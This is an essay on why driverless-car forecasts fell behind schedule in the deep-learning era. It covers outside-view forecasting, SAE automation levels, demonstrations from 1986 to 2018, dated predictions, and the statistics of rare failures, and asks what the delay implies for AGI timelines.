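# Self-driving cars as a stalled field within the deep-learning era, and what the stall implies for AI timelines

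## Outside-view forecasts and the case of the driverless car

A self-driving car steers, brakes and finds its way with little or no help from a person. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s, and since 2020 the public has been able to ride in driverless taxis in some cities. In a well-known failure of forecasting, many executives and journalists in the mid-2010s expected driverless cars to be common by about 2020, and several car companies had named that year as their target. Mitchell (2021) reviewed a handful of these predictions in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* after the year had passed and found that none had come true.

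The timing is what makes this interesting to people who care little about cars. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large collections of data, came in from the margins of computer science around 2010, and it lies behind most of what people now call AI: speech recognition, translation, image recognition, chatbots. Driverless cars use it too, above all to recognise what is on the road. Nor was the field short of money. *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, put autonomous vehicles ahead of every other application for global investment over the previous year, with $7.7 billion against $4.7 billion for the runner-up, drugs and cancer therapy. (First place meant 9.9% of the total, so AI as a whole never hung on cars.)

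If deep learning did begin a period of faster progress, in which the old disappointments stopped being a good guide, forecasters still have to work out what it means that driverless cars, one of the most heavily funded applications, fell years behind schedule during that period. The answer matters most for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Those forecasts may slip as the driverless ones did, or driving may have been unusually hard to automate.

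### How similar cases turned out

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team of academics and teachers developing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert on curriculum development how comparable teams had fared after reaching the same stage. He answered that about 40% had given up, and that he could recall none of the rest finishing in under seven years or taking more than ten. He saw no reason to think that this team was better than the others. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the curriculum.

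Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story because the expert made two forecasts of one project. The forecast on his slip of paper was an inside view, based on the work in hand, the people available and the obstacles he could foresee. His answer about the other teams was an outside view, based on how similar cases turned out and not on the details of the case at hand. The past cases a forecaster chooses for the comparison are called the reference class.

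Outside-view forecasting takes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, then collects their outcomes, then places the new case within that spread. Flyvbjerg studies large construction projects, for which the data exist. On average, rail projects exceeded their cost forecasts by 44.7%, bridges and tunnels by 33.8%, and roads by 20.4%. A planner therefore has good reason to raise the engineers' estimate for a proposed railway, even without knowing anything else about the project.

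A forecaster can estimate a date without knowing why the insiders went wrong. Flyvbjerg offers two explanations, honest optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, which is shading the numbers so that one's own project is funded instead of a rival's. The head of a driverless-car company in 2016 had plenty of reason for both, and outsiders could seldom tell which lay behind a given announcement.

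Choosing the reference class is the hard part. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) notes that it "involves both art and science". Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice gets harder with new and unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent. Both limits apply to the driverless car. A forecaster in 2015 could have classed it with new car models, attempts to automate dangerous work, or earlier promises of AI, and would probably have arrived at three quite different dates. The choice is even harder for AGI, since nobody has built anything very like it.

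### Regimes and sub-regimes

A reference class also needs a starting date, because old cases may come from conditions that no longer hold. Davidson (2021) dealt with this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which applied the outside view to AGI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his model, each year of serious effort without AGI lowers the chance that it will arrive in the next one. Davidson starts counting at what he calls the regime start-time, chosen so that failures before it are very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. His main choice is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. The absence of AGI in 1900, for example, is not evidence because nobody was trying to build it then.

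In what follows, "regime" has a slightly wider meaning: a period in which a field progresses at a different rate and by different methods than in the period before. Someone who thinks deep learning began a new regime around 2010 will discard far more of the record than Davidson did, including half a century of failed promises that rested on other methods. That may well be right, but it is also very convenient, because a forecaster who can start the record over whenever a new method arrives never has to learn from failure.

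History gives some reason for suspicion. In the 1960s and again in the early 1980s, researchers with new methods and new funding believed they had overcome earlier difficulties. Both times the methods were too brittle to deliver what researchers had promised, and funders withdrew, starting an "AI winter."

The missed forecasts for driverless cars are awkward for optimists about deep learning because they date from the deep-learning era and concern cars that used deep learning, so they can't be dismissed as out of date. One possible reply is that driving was a sub-regime, a field of application with its own predictions, funding and rate of progress. On that account, AI can improve quickly in text and images while improving slowly in driving, and a delay in driving is little evidence about text. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what held the cars back. If the cause was peculiar to driving,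 such as the risk that a mistake kills a stranger, the delay should have few implications for other fields. If the cause was a general weakness of deep learning, such as poor performance in situations that the training data did not cover, the same weakness should appear in other fields.

Even the worse outcome would be limited evidence, because Flyvbjerg's second step requires a sufficient number of past cases and the driverless car is only one. A forecaster can add it to a reference class or take it as a reason to doubt the class in use, but a single case does not provide a distribution of outcomes. Much therefore depends on judgement about what it resembles. Davidson acknowledged that such judgements are highly subjective, and his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18% depending on the inputs he chose.

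### A delay without a winter

In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott, whom Mitchell quotes, described how an AI winter might begin. In his scenario, "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", every start-up fails, a backlash follows, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. A winter did begin about five years later. Three decades after that, driverless cars again failed to arrive on time, with far more money at stake, but the rest of McDermott's scenario did not follow.

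The claim that the wider field did not contract needs a qualification, because investment in AI fell for two years. In mid-2021, Mitchell thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue, and investment over the next two years seemed to support her view. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), global corporate investment in AI, which includes acquisitions and share offerings as well as private funding rounds, fell from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $253.3 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. This 44% drop was serious, but mergers and acquisitions accounted for more than half of it, and the 2023 total was still nearly twice the 2019 figure. Investment then recovered to $253.0 billion in 2024 and reached $581.7 billion in 2025. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer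 or the internet had spread. The claim therefore holds for the use and ability of AI, which kept growing through a short dip in funding.

A missed deadline in one large application, driverless cars, was not enough to cause an AI winter, but one could still come later. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider a winter plausible and list a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible triggers.

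A "stall" in self-driving cars can refer to capability, deployment or investment. Capability stalls when the best existing system stops improving at the task. Deployment stalls when the system does not reach roads and customers by the expected date. Investment stalls when funders withdraw or put their money elsewhere. Here, "stall" means a period in which deployment falls years behind forecasts and investment shrinks, whether or not capability is improving.

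Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first time a capability exists anywhere, its use in everyday products, and its measurable effect on society. They think much of the disagreement over AGI dates comes from conflating these. Their example of a long gap is electric power, which factories first adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across American manufacturing. Their example of a short gap is ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Driverless cars look closer to electric power, because they can't be deployed just by downloading software. Somebody also has to build each vehicle, fit it with sensors, maintain it and get permission to run it.

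Authorities can also withdraw permission. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues mention in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* that authorities granted licences for robotaxis in San Francisco, then temporarily revoked them after strong objections from residents. They also describe large carmakers that turned away from driverless cars, at least for a time, to work on simpler assistance features. Investment in driverless cars stalled there, while driver assistance saw something like a boom. A late launch is therefore weak evidence about what the technology could do unless we know what caused the delay.

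### Assistance and driverless operation

The simpler features differ in kind from driverless operation, and the standard vocabulary exists largely to mark that difference. The vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | Name | Who watches the road | Who copes when the feature reaches its limits |
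|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance (steering or speed) | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation (steering and speed) | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set conditions | The system, which can stop safely by itself |
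| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels apply to features, not cars, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable on a given stretch of road. A feature's operational design domain is where and when engineers designed it to work, for example on certain streets, up to a certain speed, and not in snow. A Level 4 taxi needs no driver inside its domain and does not operate outside it, while Level 5 has no such limits. Even specialists such as Dong and colleagues blur this distinction, describing Level 4 as driving without supervision "under all conditions", which is closer to Level 5.

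The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 revision of the standard named Levels 1 and 2 driver support systems and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems. A chart of the levels in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), states that "you are driving" when a support feature is on, even if your feet are off the pedals and your hands are idle.

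A Level 2 system that steers, brakes and changes lanes across a whole country may still be far from driverless operation, which means driving on public roads with no person in the car who is responsible for the driving. When the software misreads a lane marking, the human supervisor corrects it, and the feature remains useful and perhaps even safe. Without a supervisor, the car acts on the same mistake in traffic unless it detects the problem and stops. A support feature can therefore work nearly everywhere despite being wrong fairly often. Companies have begun driverless operation in a few districts they know well because a car without a supervisor has to be right almost every time.

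Testing sits between the two. Companies usually put a trained driver behind the wheel of a car they hope to run without one, and they count disengagements, which happen when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. The count is only a rough guide to progress, because it depends on the roads the company chose and how nervous the driver was, and because not every takeover prevents a crash.

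A car with an empty driver's seat may still rely on human help. The revised standard added definitions for remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle from elsewhere, and remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving itself while a person answers a question or confirms a choice, such as whether it may pass a lorry blocking the lane. In 2021 the magazine's writer thought both were "a bit over the horizon". Remote human backup has since become a normal part of driverless services, which still count as driverless because nobody in the car is responsible for the driving. How often the cars request help affects what the services cost and is evidence of how much the software can do alone.

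### Four milestones

"Self-driving cars by 2020" could have meant many things, and the people who said it rarely specified. Four milestones make the later comparisons possible:

- One driverless ride: a car completes a trip on public roads with no responsible person in it. One good day on a suitable route is enough.
- A paid driverless service in one city. Now the car must cope with ordinary traffic day after day, and a regulator has to agree.
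- Service in ten cities, which shows that the company can repeat the feat without starting from scratch each time, and can presumably find the money to do so.
- Driving anywhere a person can. This is Level 5, and it has no boundary behind which to keep the hard cases.

Much of today's disagreement comes from confusing the last two. Stanford HAI, in the technical chapter of its 2026 index, describes autonomous vehicles as "having reached mass-scale deployment", with promising early safety records. United Nations University, in a commentary on the same index, agrees that the cars now run at real scale in the United States and China, but says they are limited to favourable conditions and have remote human backup. Both descriptions can be true, because cars that operate in many cities still can't drive everywhere. Whether the older forecasts came true also depends on what they meant. Anyone who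 promised self-driving cars by 2020 was on time if they meant a paid driverless service in one city, since Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, opened one to the public in Phoenix that year. If they meant a car that can go anywhere a person can, the promise is still unkept in late 2026.

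## Demonstrations and predictions, 1986 to 2018

Most of the people who promised driverless cars by 2020 had seen a car drive itself, and some had ridden in one. Engineers had been staging such demonstrations for thirty years by then. The cars generally did what their builders claimed, but under conditions that the builders or organisers had arranged, and onlookers tended to forget that.

### A van in a park

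In the autumn of 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh sent a Chevrolet van called the Navlab along a narrow, winding asphalt path in a park next to the campus. *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1987) describes how the van followed the path. A camera took a picture, and the software classified each point as road or not-road by its colour, then used the points as votes on where the path lay. To keep the voting simple, the software assumed that the path was straight, flat and constant in width, which was nearly true within a single picture but not over longer distances. It then updated its record of the road's colour and took the next picture. A laser scanner checked for obstacles, and if a jogger left no room to pass, the van stopped and waited.

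The van made the trip many tens of times without leaving the path or hitting anything, and Thorpe and Kanade reported a failure rate close to zero for the road-finding method. They also reported the system's limits. The van moved at 10 centimetres a second, "a slow shuffle" in their words, and took about 17 minutes to cover a hundred metres. Leaves or snow could make the path and its surroundings look alike, and the sun coming out from behind a cloud could change every colour between one picture and the next. At a fork, the software returned whichever branch looked bigger.

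Later retellings have made the 1986 demonstration sound closer to a finished self-driving car than it was. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that it showed a truck driving itself on roads. The vehicle was actually a van moving slowly along a footpath.

In 1995 another Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while a person worked the accelerator and brake. That figure overstated how much of the problem had been solved. Thorpe, Hebert and colleagues on the Navlab team had written in *Toward Autonomous Driving* (1991) that perception "continues to be an obstacle", meaning that the computer still struggled to interpret sensor data in bad weather, in bad light and on changing roads.

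### The desert and the staged city

The next demonstrations were races. Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered prize money to speed development. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. According to the agency's report to Congress, DARPA (2006), the best covered about 7 miles.

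Nineteen months later, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and 21 of the 23 starters got farther than the best vehicle of the year before. Stanford University's car, Stanley, finished in just under seven hours and won $2 million. The team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, said, "The impossible has been achieved" (Orenstein, 2005, *Computerized Car Is Champ*).

The jump between the two results was remarkable, but DARPA had made some of the driving decisions in advance. It gave each team the route two hours before the start and set the speed for each stretch, from 10 miles an hour on dangerous ground to 40 on a dry lake bed. The cars still had to hold a narrow track, miss the utility poles beside it and take more than 50 sharp turns, but they did not have to predict what pedestrians would do or find a gap in oncoming traffic. A crew followed each car with a switch that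 could stop it by radio. The typical entry also did far worse than the winner, and the car in the middle of the ranking gave out after 26 miles, a fifth of the way.

For the third race, in November 2007, the organisers added moving traffic and used a staged city in Victorville, California (DARPA, 2014). The cars had to merge, overtake, park and cross junctions, and the judges marked them on both their time and how well they followed California's driving rules. Six finished, the fastest in just over four hours.

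DARPA's urban trial answered the objection that the earlier races had been held in the desert. But it left out most of what makes a real city difficult to drive in, since the organisers controlled the streets and the whole trial lasted one day. In an account archived not long afterwards, DARPA reasonably took the result as proof that urban driving without a driver "could become a reality". DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, a later page, credits the races with creating a research community that would make fleets of autonomous cars "a near certainty" within a decade. No result on the course supports that much larger claim.

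### A driving test and a perfect drive

Google started its own project in 2009 and at first kept quiet about it. In May 2012 one of its cars passed a Nevada state driving test on a 14-mile route in Las Vegas. The route had no roundabouts, no school zones and no railway crossings without signals. Nevada required two people in any car being tested, one of them behind the wheel.

By the summer of 2015 Google's cars had covered nearly two million miles and been in 14 minor accidents, all of which the company blamed on other drivers. This was much better evidence than a race, because the cars were on public roads and had to handle whatever they met there. But a trained person sat ready to take over, so the accident count measures the software and the human together, and it leaves out any mistake the human caught in time.

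Karpathy became optimistic around then, after a friend who worked on the project took him for a ride through Palo Alto in "2014 or something like that", as he told Patel. The drive was perfect, and he thought the finished product was very close. Although he trained neural networks for a living, he had seen only one trip, on streets near the company's headquarters, and a car that failed once a week could have completed that trip just as well.

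### What deep learning added to the car

The ride took place when the hardest part of the problem, recognising objects, seemed to be becoming solvable. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, beat older methods of recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin, and within a few years most of the field was training similar networks.

In 1986 the Navlab's engineers decided that colour separates road from grass and wrote that rule into the program. When leaves covered both, the program had no other way to tell them apart. A deep network instead starts from a large collection of labelled pictures and adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Its engineers don't specify whether it should rely on colour, outline or texture. If it makes mistakes on leafy roads, they can collect and label pictures of leafy roads,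 then train it again.

This was particularly useful for driverless cars. Five of the six finishers in 2007 carried the same make of laser scanner, which was very good at measuring an object's distance but much worse at identifying it. A knee-high shape at the kerb might be a bin or a child, and a careful driver treats the two very differently. A network trained on camera images could identify which it was.

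The rest of the job understandably looked small. Driving seemed to break down into knowing where the car is, seeing what is around it, planning a path and working the controls. Cars in the races had done all of these, although they had managed the seeing only in simplified surroundings, and computer vision was now improving every year. Karpathy, speaking of AI in general and not of cars, told Patel that people had felt they might have "a check mark next to the visual cortex".

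The optimists argued, reasonably, that earlier failures had come from hand-written vision programs, which were being phased out. They claimed that a new regime, in the sense used above, had begun, and they were right about vision.

The list misled them in other ways. Recognising a person in the road is not enough to establish what the person wants. In Patel's example, somebody is waving traffic down the road, and the car has to understand the wave as well as label the person correctly. The networks of those years also learned one task each, so an image classifier had no general knowledge of roadworks, parades or drunks. Cars had demonstrated the other abilities on the list in a desert with fixed speeds and in a staged city. Planning a path past parked lorries and impatient cyclists is harder than the path planning they did there.

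### The dated predictions

Between 2012 and 2018, many prominent people predicted the year self-driving cars would arrive. The fullest list of predictions is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay that uses driverless cars as a warning to AGI forecasters. The essay lists 31 predictions made between 1940 and 2023. Those made up to 1973 put self-driving 15 or 20 years away. All seven listed from 2016, when deep learning was in the news, put it three to five years away.

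The table gives a selection of forecasts. Except in Musk's rows, the speakers and years come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who don't record the wording. The last column gives the speaker's words or the announced aim where known, and a dash where only the year is recorded.

| Speaker | Made | For | What was promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder of Google | 2012 | 2017 | – |
| Nissan's chief executive and a deputy | 2013 | 2020 | Several driverless models launched |
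| A director of Google's car project, later Waymo | 2014 | 2017–2020 | – |
| Ford's chief executive | 2015 | 2020 | – |
| Uber's chief executive | 2015 | 2030 | – |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | 2017 | "we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years" |
| Baidu's chief scientist | 2016 | 2019 | – |
| Volkswagen | 2016 | 2019 | – |
| Delphi and Mobileye, suppliers to carmakers | 2016 | 2019 | – |
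| Ford's chief executive | 2016 | 2021 | A Level 4 car in commercial operation, with no steering wheel or pedals |
| BMW's chief executive | 2016 | 2021 | A "highly and fully automated" car on the market |
| Lyft's chief executive | 2016 | 2021 | – |
| Nvidia's chief executive | 2017 | 2021 | – |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | March 2018 | End of 2019 | "Self-driving will encompass all modes of driving by the end of next year" |

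The last column matters more than the dates because the predictions are about different events. Ford could have kept its promise of a Level 4 car with a taxi that worked in part of one city. BMW meant a car on the market. Musk's 2018 statement covers every kind of driving. Listing all three under "year of self-driving" would wrongly make them look like estimates of the same event.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly admit this in a note. They read "widespread" or "available for sale" into some of the predictions, and concede that on a looser reading, test fleets and pilot taxi services would make some of them true. A grade of "overoptimistic" may therefore depend on a word the speaker never used. Most of the carmakers were still wrong, because they were talking about their own products and did not have them. But the table isn't a reliable count of failures unless it is checked against what each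 person said.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk forecast often and, unlike most of the others, left a long record in his own words. In September 2013 he expected Teslas to drive 90% of their miles by themselves within three years. In October 2014 he thought a passenger would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination by about 2023. In December 2015 he predicted complete autonomy in two years, which moved his date up by about six years.

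In June 2016 Elon Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and expected regulators to need at least a year longer than engineers. That October he said a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In February 2018 he said the same drive was three months away, "six months at the outside". In November 2018 he expected full self-driving the following year. Each year from 2019 to 2023, he forecast some version of it for that year or the next. In January 2026 he expected fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of that year, if regulators allowed them.

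His forecasts went from several years away to about one year away, and then stayed there. A forecast that is always a year away is very little help in predicting when something will happen, though it may reflect how the forecaster feels. He can't have made these forecasts out of ignorance of the difficulty. In May 2017 he remarked that getting the system to work 99.9% of the time was not the real trick, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand, and in the same answer he estimated that solving the problem would take about two years.

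One of his more modest forecasts largely came true. In October 2014 he also said that the next year's Teslas would handle most motorway driving, and in October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot for motorways. But Autopilot was driver assistance, and a person still had to watch the road.

Investors later sued Tesla, claiming that such statements had misled them about when the technology would be ready. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case but left them free to file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", the kind of vague optimism companies are known for, which in effect meant that nobody should have relied on them as forecasts.

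### Who believed them

The table may not be a good record of what experts thought, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come close to treating it as one. They offer it as a sign of how often early demonstrations "have fooled forecasters". But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who made bets on the question in 2016, wrote in 2023 that the story of wild overoptimism did not match his experience.

Christiano had asked people whether members of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten American cities by July 2023. He thought the chances were a little better than even. Nearly everyone he asked, in technology companies, universities and the industry itself, thought 50% was too high. The three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. In his view, the case for wild optimism rested on company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk.

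If he is right that his acquaintances doubted the cars would reach ten cities in time, they can't have believed the carmakers' stronger promises either, because widespread self-driving by 2020 would have put the cars in ten cities years before the deadline. They could still have expected a pilot service in one suburb.

Christiano's evidence has weaknesses. Three engineers is a small sample, and he was recalling their views seven years later, when the outcome was known. Someone looking for people to bet against will also tend to meet those who disagree. And some of the optimists had nothing to sell. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list a 2016 forecast for 2020 from the standing committee of AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford. Karpathy had no product to sell either when he took his ride and concluded that self-driving was close. Baidu's chief scientist and the director at Google's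 car project also knew the technology well, although their employers had an interest in the answer.

Proper surveys would be better evidence than recollections, but the one survey on the list mainly shows how surveys can mislead. The 1973 entry is a forecast of 1993 by "25% of AI experts surveyed". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders grade it as overoptimistic, which is right for that quarter. The other three quarters presumably expected a later date or none, so a writer with the opposite thesis could cite the same survey as proof of expert caution.

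Allyn-Feuer reports that in 2016, when several carmakers were promising Level 4 cars by 2021, he wrote that such cars would not be on the market or near it by then, because of the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. He counts this as a success, though that depends on how the prediction is read. It was right about the carmakers, but less clearly right about Level 4 in general, because Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix were open to the public by the end of 2020.

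Opinion was probably split, partly by how close people were to the work and partly by whom they were talking to. People speaking in public for a company gave early dates. Clever outsiders who had enjoyed a good ride were too hopeful. Some engineers, asked privately for a probability, were sceptical about ten cities by mid-2023, and they were right. The evidence about these engineers is thin, but it fits the incentives described earlier, since an engineer speaking privately had no funding round to protect.

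### What a valuation says about the odds

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that companies and their investors spent about $100 billion on self-driving technology over a decade. This spending looks like better evidence that they expected the technology to work, because investors stood to lose the money.

Investors needn't have thought success was likely. An investor should pay roughly the chance of success multiplied by what the company would be worth if it succeeded, discounted for the wait. Suppose a company that succeeds at driverless taxis would be worth $500 billion, and its price today is $30 billion, the valuation that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report for Waymo. If the payoff were immediate, that price would imply a 6% chance of success. With a discount of 10% a year, it would imply about 10% if the payoff were five years away and about 25% if it were fifteen years away. If success were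 worth only $60 billion and came immediately, the same price would imply a 50% chance.

The same price can therefore reflect a small chance of an early payoff or a fair chance of a late one, so a forecaster can't infer a date from the price alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that the market for automated driving could be worth $2 trillion a year. For a market that large, spending $100 billion over ten years is a reasonable gamble even for people who expect to lose. Carmakers may also have spent the money as insurance in case a rival succeeded first.

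Valuations in the billions show that at least some investors thought success was possible, but they are the weakest evidence about what doubters believed. The most hopeful bidders tend to set the price of a private company, because people who think the price is absurd have no easy way to bet against it and stay out.

### Which forecasts survive

The doubters are missing from the list of predictions for much the same reason. People who expect driverless cars to take a long time seldom announce a year, and those who do get little press coverage. In 2006 Foresight, a British think-tank, published a report that predicted driverless cars on the country's roads by 2056, but nobody mentions it in discussions of hype. Even within the table, the head of Uber named 2030 while his competitors were naming 2020 and 2021. His date hasn't arrived yet, so nobody cites his prediction as either wrong or cautious.

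Musk made eight of the 31 statements listed. The count is accurate, but his statements are not independent opinions, and a reader who skims the column will think more people agreed than did.

The grading adds another bias. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compiled the list in 2023, they believed self-driving had not yet arrived, so they had to grade the 27 predictions with earlier dates as overoptimistic and the four with later dates as unknown. No forecast could be graded "about right" or "too pessimistic" until self-driving arrived.

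## Why a good demonstration says little about rare failures

Karpathy's perfect ride around Palo Alto did count as evidence, and a short calculation shows for how much. Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of failing in every mile. A failure can be whatever the observer cares about, from a missed turning to a death. The chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the worst car that could plausibly have managed the ride, set that chance at 5%:

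(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n miles with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three failures per n miles.

A car that drives 100 miles without a failure might still fail as often as once every 33 miles. The Nevada driving test that Google's car passed in 2012 covered 14 miles, so even a flawless run would have been compatible with a failure about every five miles.

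An onlooker can't tell from one clean drive how reliable a car is. A car that fails on average once every 1,000 miles gets through a 100-mile drive about 90% of the time, and one that fails once every 100,000 miles gets through 99.9% of the time. The second car is a hundred times as reliable, but a passenger who sees each complete the drive can't tell them apart. The drive does rule out a very unreliable car, since one that failed on average every ten miles would finish cleanly about once in 22,000 attempts. People who had doubted that a computer could drive at all were therefore right to change their minds after a good demonstration, but it was a mistake to infer from it when self-driving cars would be ready.

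In practice, even the 3/n bound is too low. It holds only if the demonstration miles are a fair sample of future miles, but the company usually picks the street, the hour and the weather. The public must also be as likely to hear about a bad drive as a good one. If twenty teams each drive 100 miles in cars that fail once every 33 miles on average, about one team will finish without a failure, and its trip will be the one newspapers report.

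### Hundreds of millions of miles

Deaths are the most important failures on the road, and human drivers cause them very rarely. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that it was no worse. That is the same distance as 2.75 million repetitions of the faultless 100-mile drive.

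*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, gives that figure and the answers to two harder questions. The years in brackets are how long an imaginary fleet of 100 cars would take, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. In 2016 Google had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

| What the test must establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
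|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no failure during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

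The figure in the second row is much larger than the first because measuring a rate requires waiting for failures. To know a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester has to count about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96, failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The third row assumes a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, and gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A 50% chance would take 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the imaginary fleet.

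Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these numbers low. They treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, though it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They also assumed that the car stays the same throughout the test. Companies update their software every few weeks or months, so strictly speaking, the miles driven before an update are evidence about a different driver.

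Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody can prove a driverless car safe by test-driving it before launch looks right for deaths. It gives no reason to think that the cars are dangerous, and it would imply a late launch only if regulators insisted on that kind of proof, which they didn't. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million miles on public roads by the end of 2018 (Waymo, 2019), and it opened its driverless service in Phoenix two years later. By its own count, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, about the smallest of the three mileages that Kalra and Paddock had calculated for deaths ten years earlier. Its published comparisons with human drivers concern injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count. *Driving to Safety* was right as a warning about faultless demonstrations, but it would have been badly wrong to read it in 2016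 as a forecast that no service could open for decades.

### Ten thousand rare situations

Those calculations are about proving that a finished car is safe, and in the 2010s nobody had a finished car. Companies drove, found failures, fixed them and drove again. Whether enough miles of this would eliminate the failures, as it was natural to expect, depends on how many different causes the failures have.

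A car might handle 10,000 types of situation badly, each of which turns up once per 10 million miles on average. One could be a sofa in the fast lane, another a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each type is negligible on its own, but together they make the car fail once every 1,000 miles.

Suppose a car can fail in 10,000 different ways, each occurring on average once every 10 million miles, so that the car fails about once every 1,000 miles. If the company drives it a million miles, the chance of meeting any given type of failure is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The company will see about a thousand failures, of some 950 types. If the engineers then permanently fix every type they have met, about 9,050 types remain and the car fails once every 1,105 miles, so it goes only about a tenth farther between failures than before.

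If they continue to 10 million miles, they will have seen 63% of the types, and the car will fail once every 2,718 miles. At 100 million miles, the expected number of unseen types is less than one half, and the average rate drops to one failure per 22 million miles. An investor who judged the project at 10 million miles would probably have sold, because it looks hopeless for a very long time before it succeeds rather suddenly.

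Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made a similar comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). He described two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen each type about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After the same distance, its engineers have seen 1% of the types, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

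At the start of testing, no one can tell those two cars apart from the failure rate alone, but the engineers can by checking whether failures repeat. If the same few problems keep coming back, there are few types of failure and testing will find them all. If almost every failure is new, as in the first million miles of the 10,000-type example, most types haven't appeared yet. How often failures repeat is better evidence for a forecaster than miles driven, but companies seldom publish it.

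Both examples unrealistically give every type of problem the same frequency. On real roads, some problems turn up daily and others once in the life of a fleet. Such a spread is often described by a power law, in which situations are ranked from most common to rarest and frequency falls as some power of the rank. With a steep power law, where the power is 2, the tenth most common situation turns up a hundredth as often as the most common. With a gentler one, where the power is 1.5, it turns up about a thirtieth as often. The table starts all three cars at one failure per 1,000 miles and again assumes that engineers fix every problem they encounter.

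| Test miles driven | Miles per failure, 10,000 equally rare types | Miles per failure, steep power law | Miles per failure, gentle power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1,105 | 46,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 million | 2,718 | 145,000 | 23,000 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 458,000 | 49,000 |

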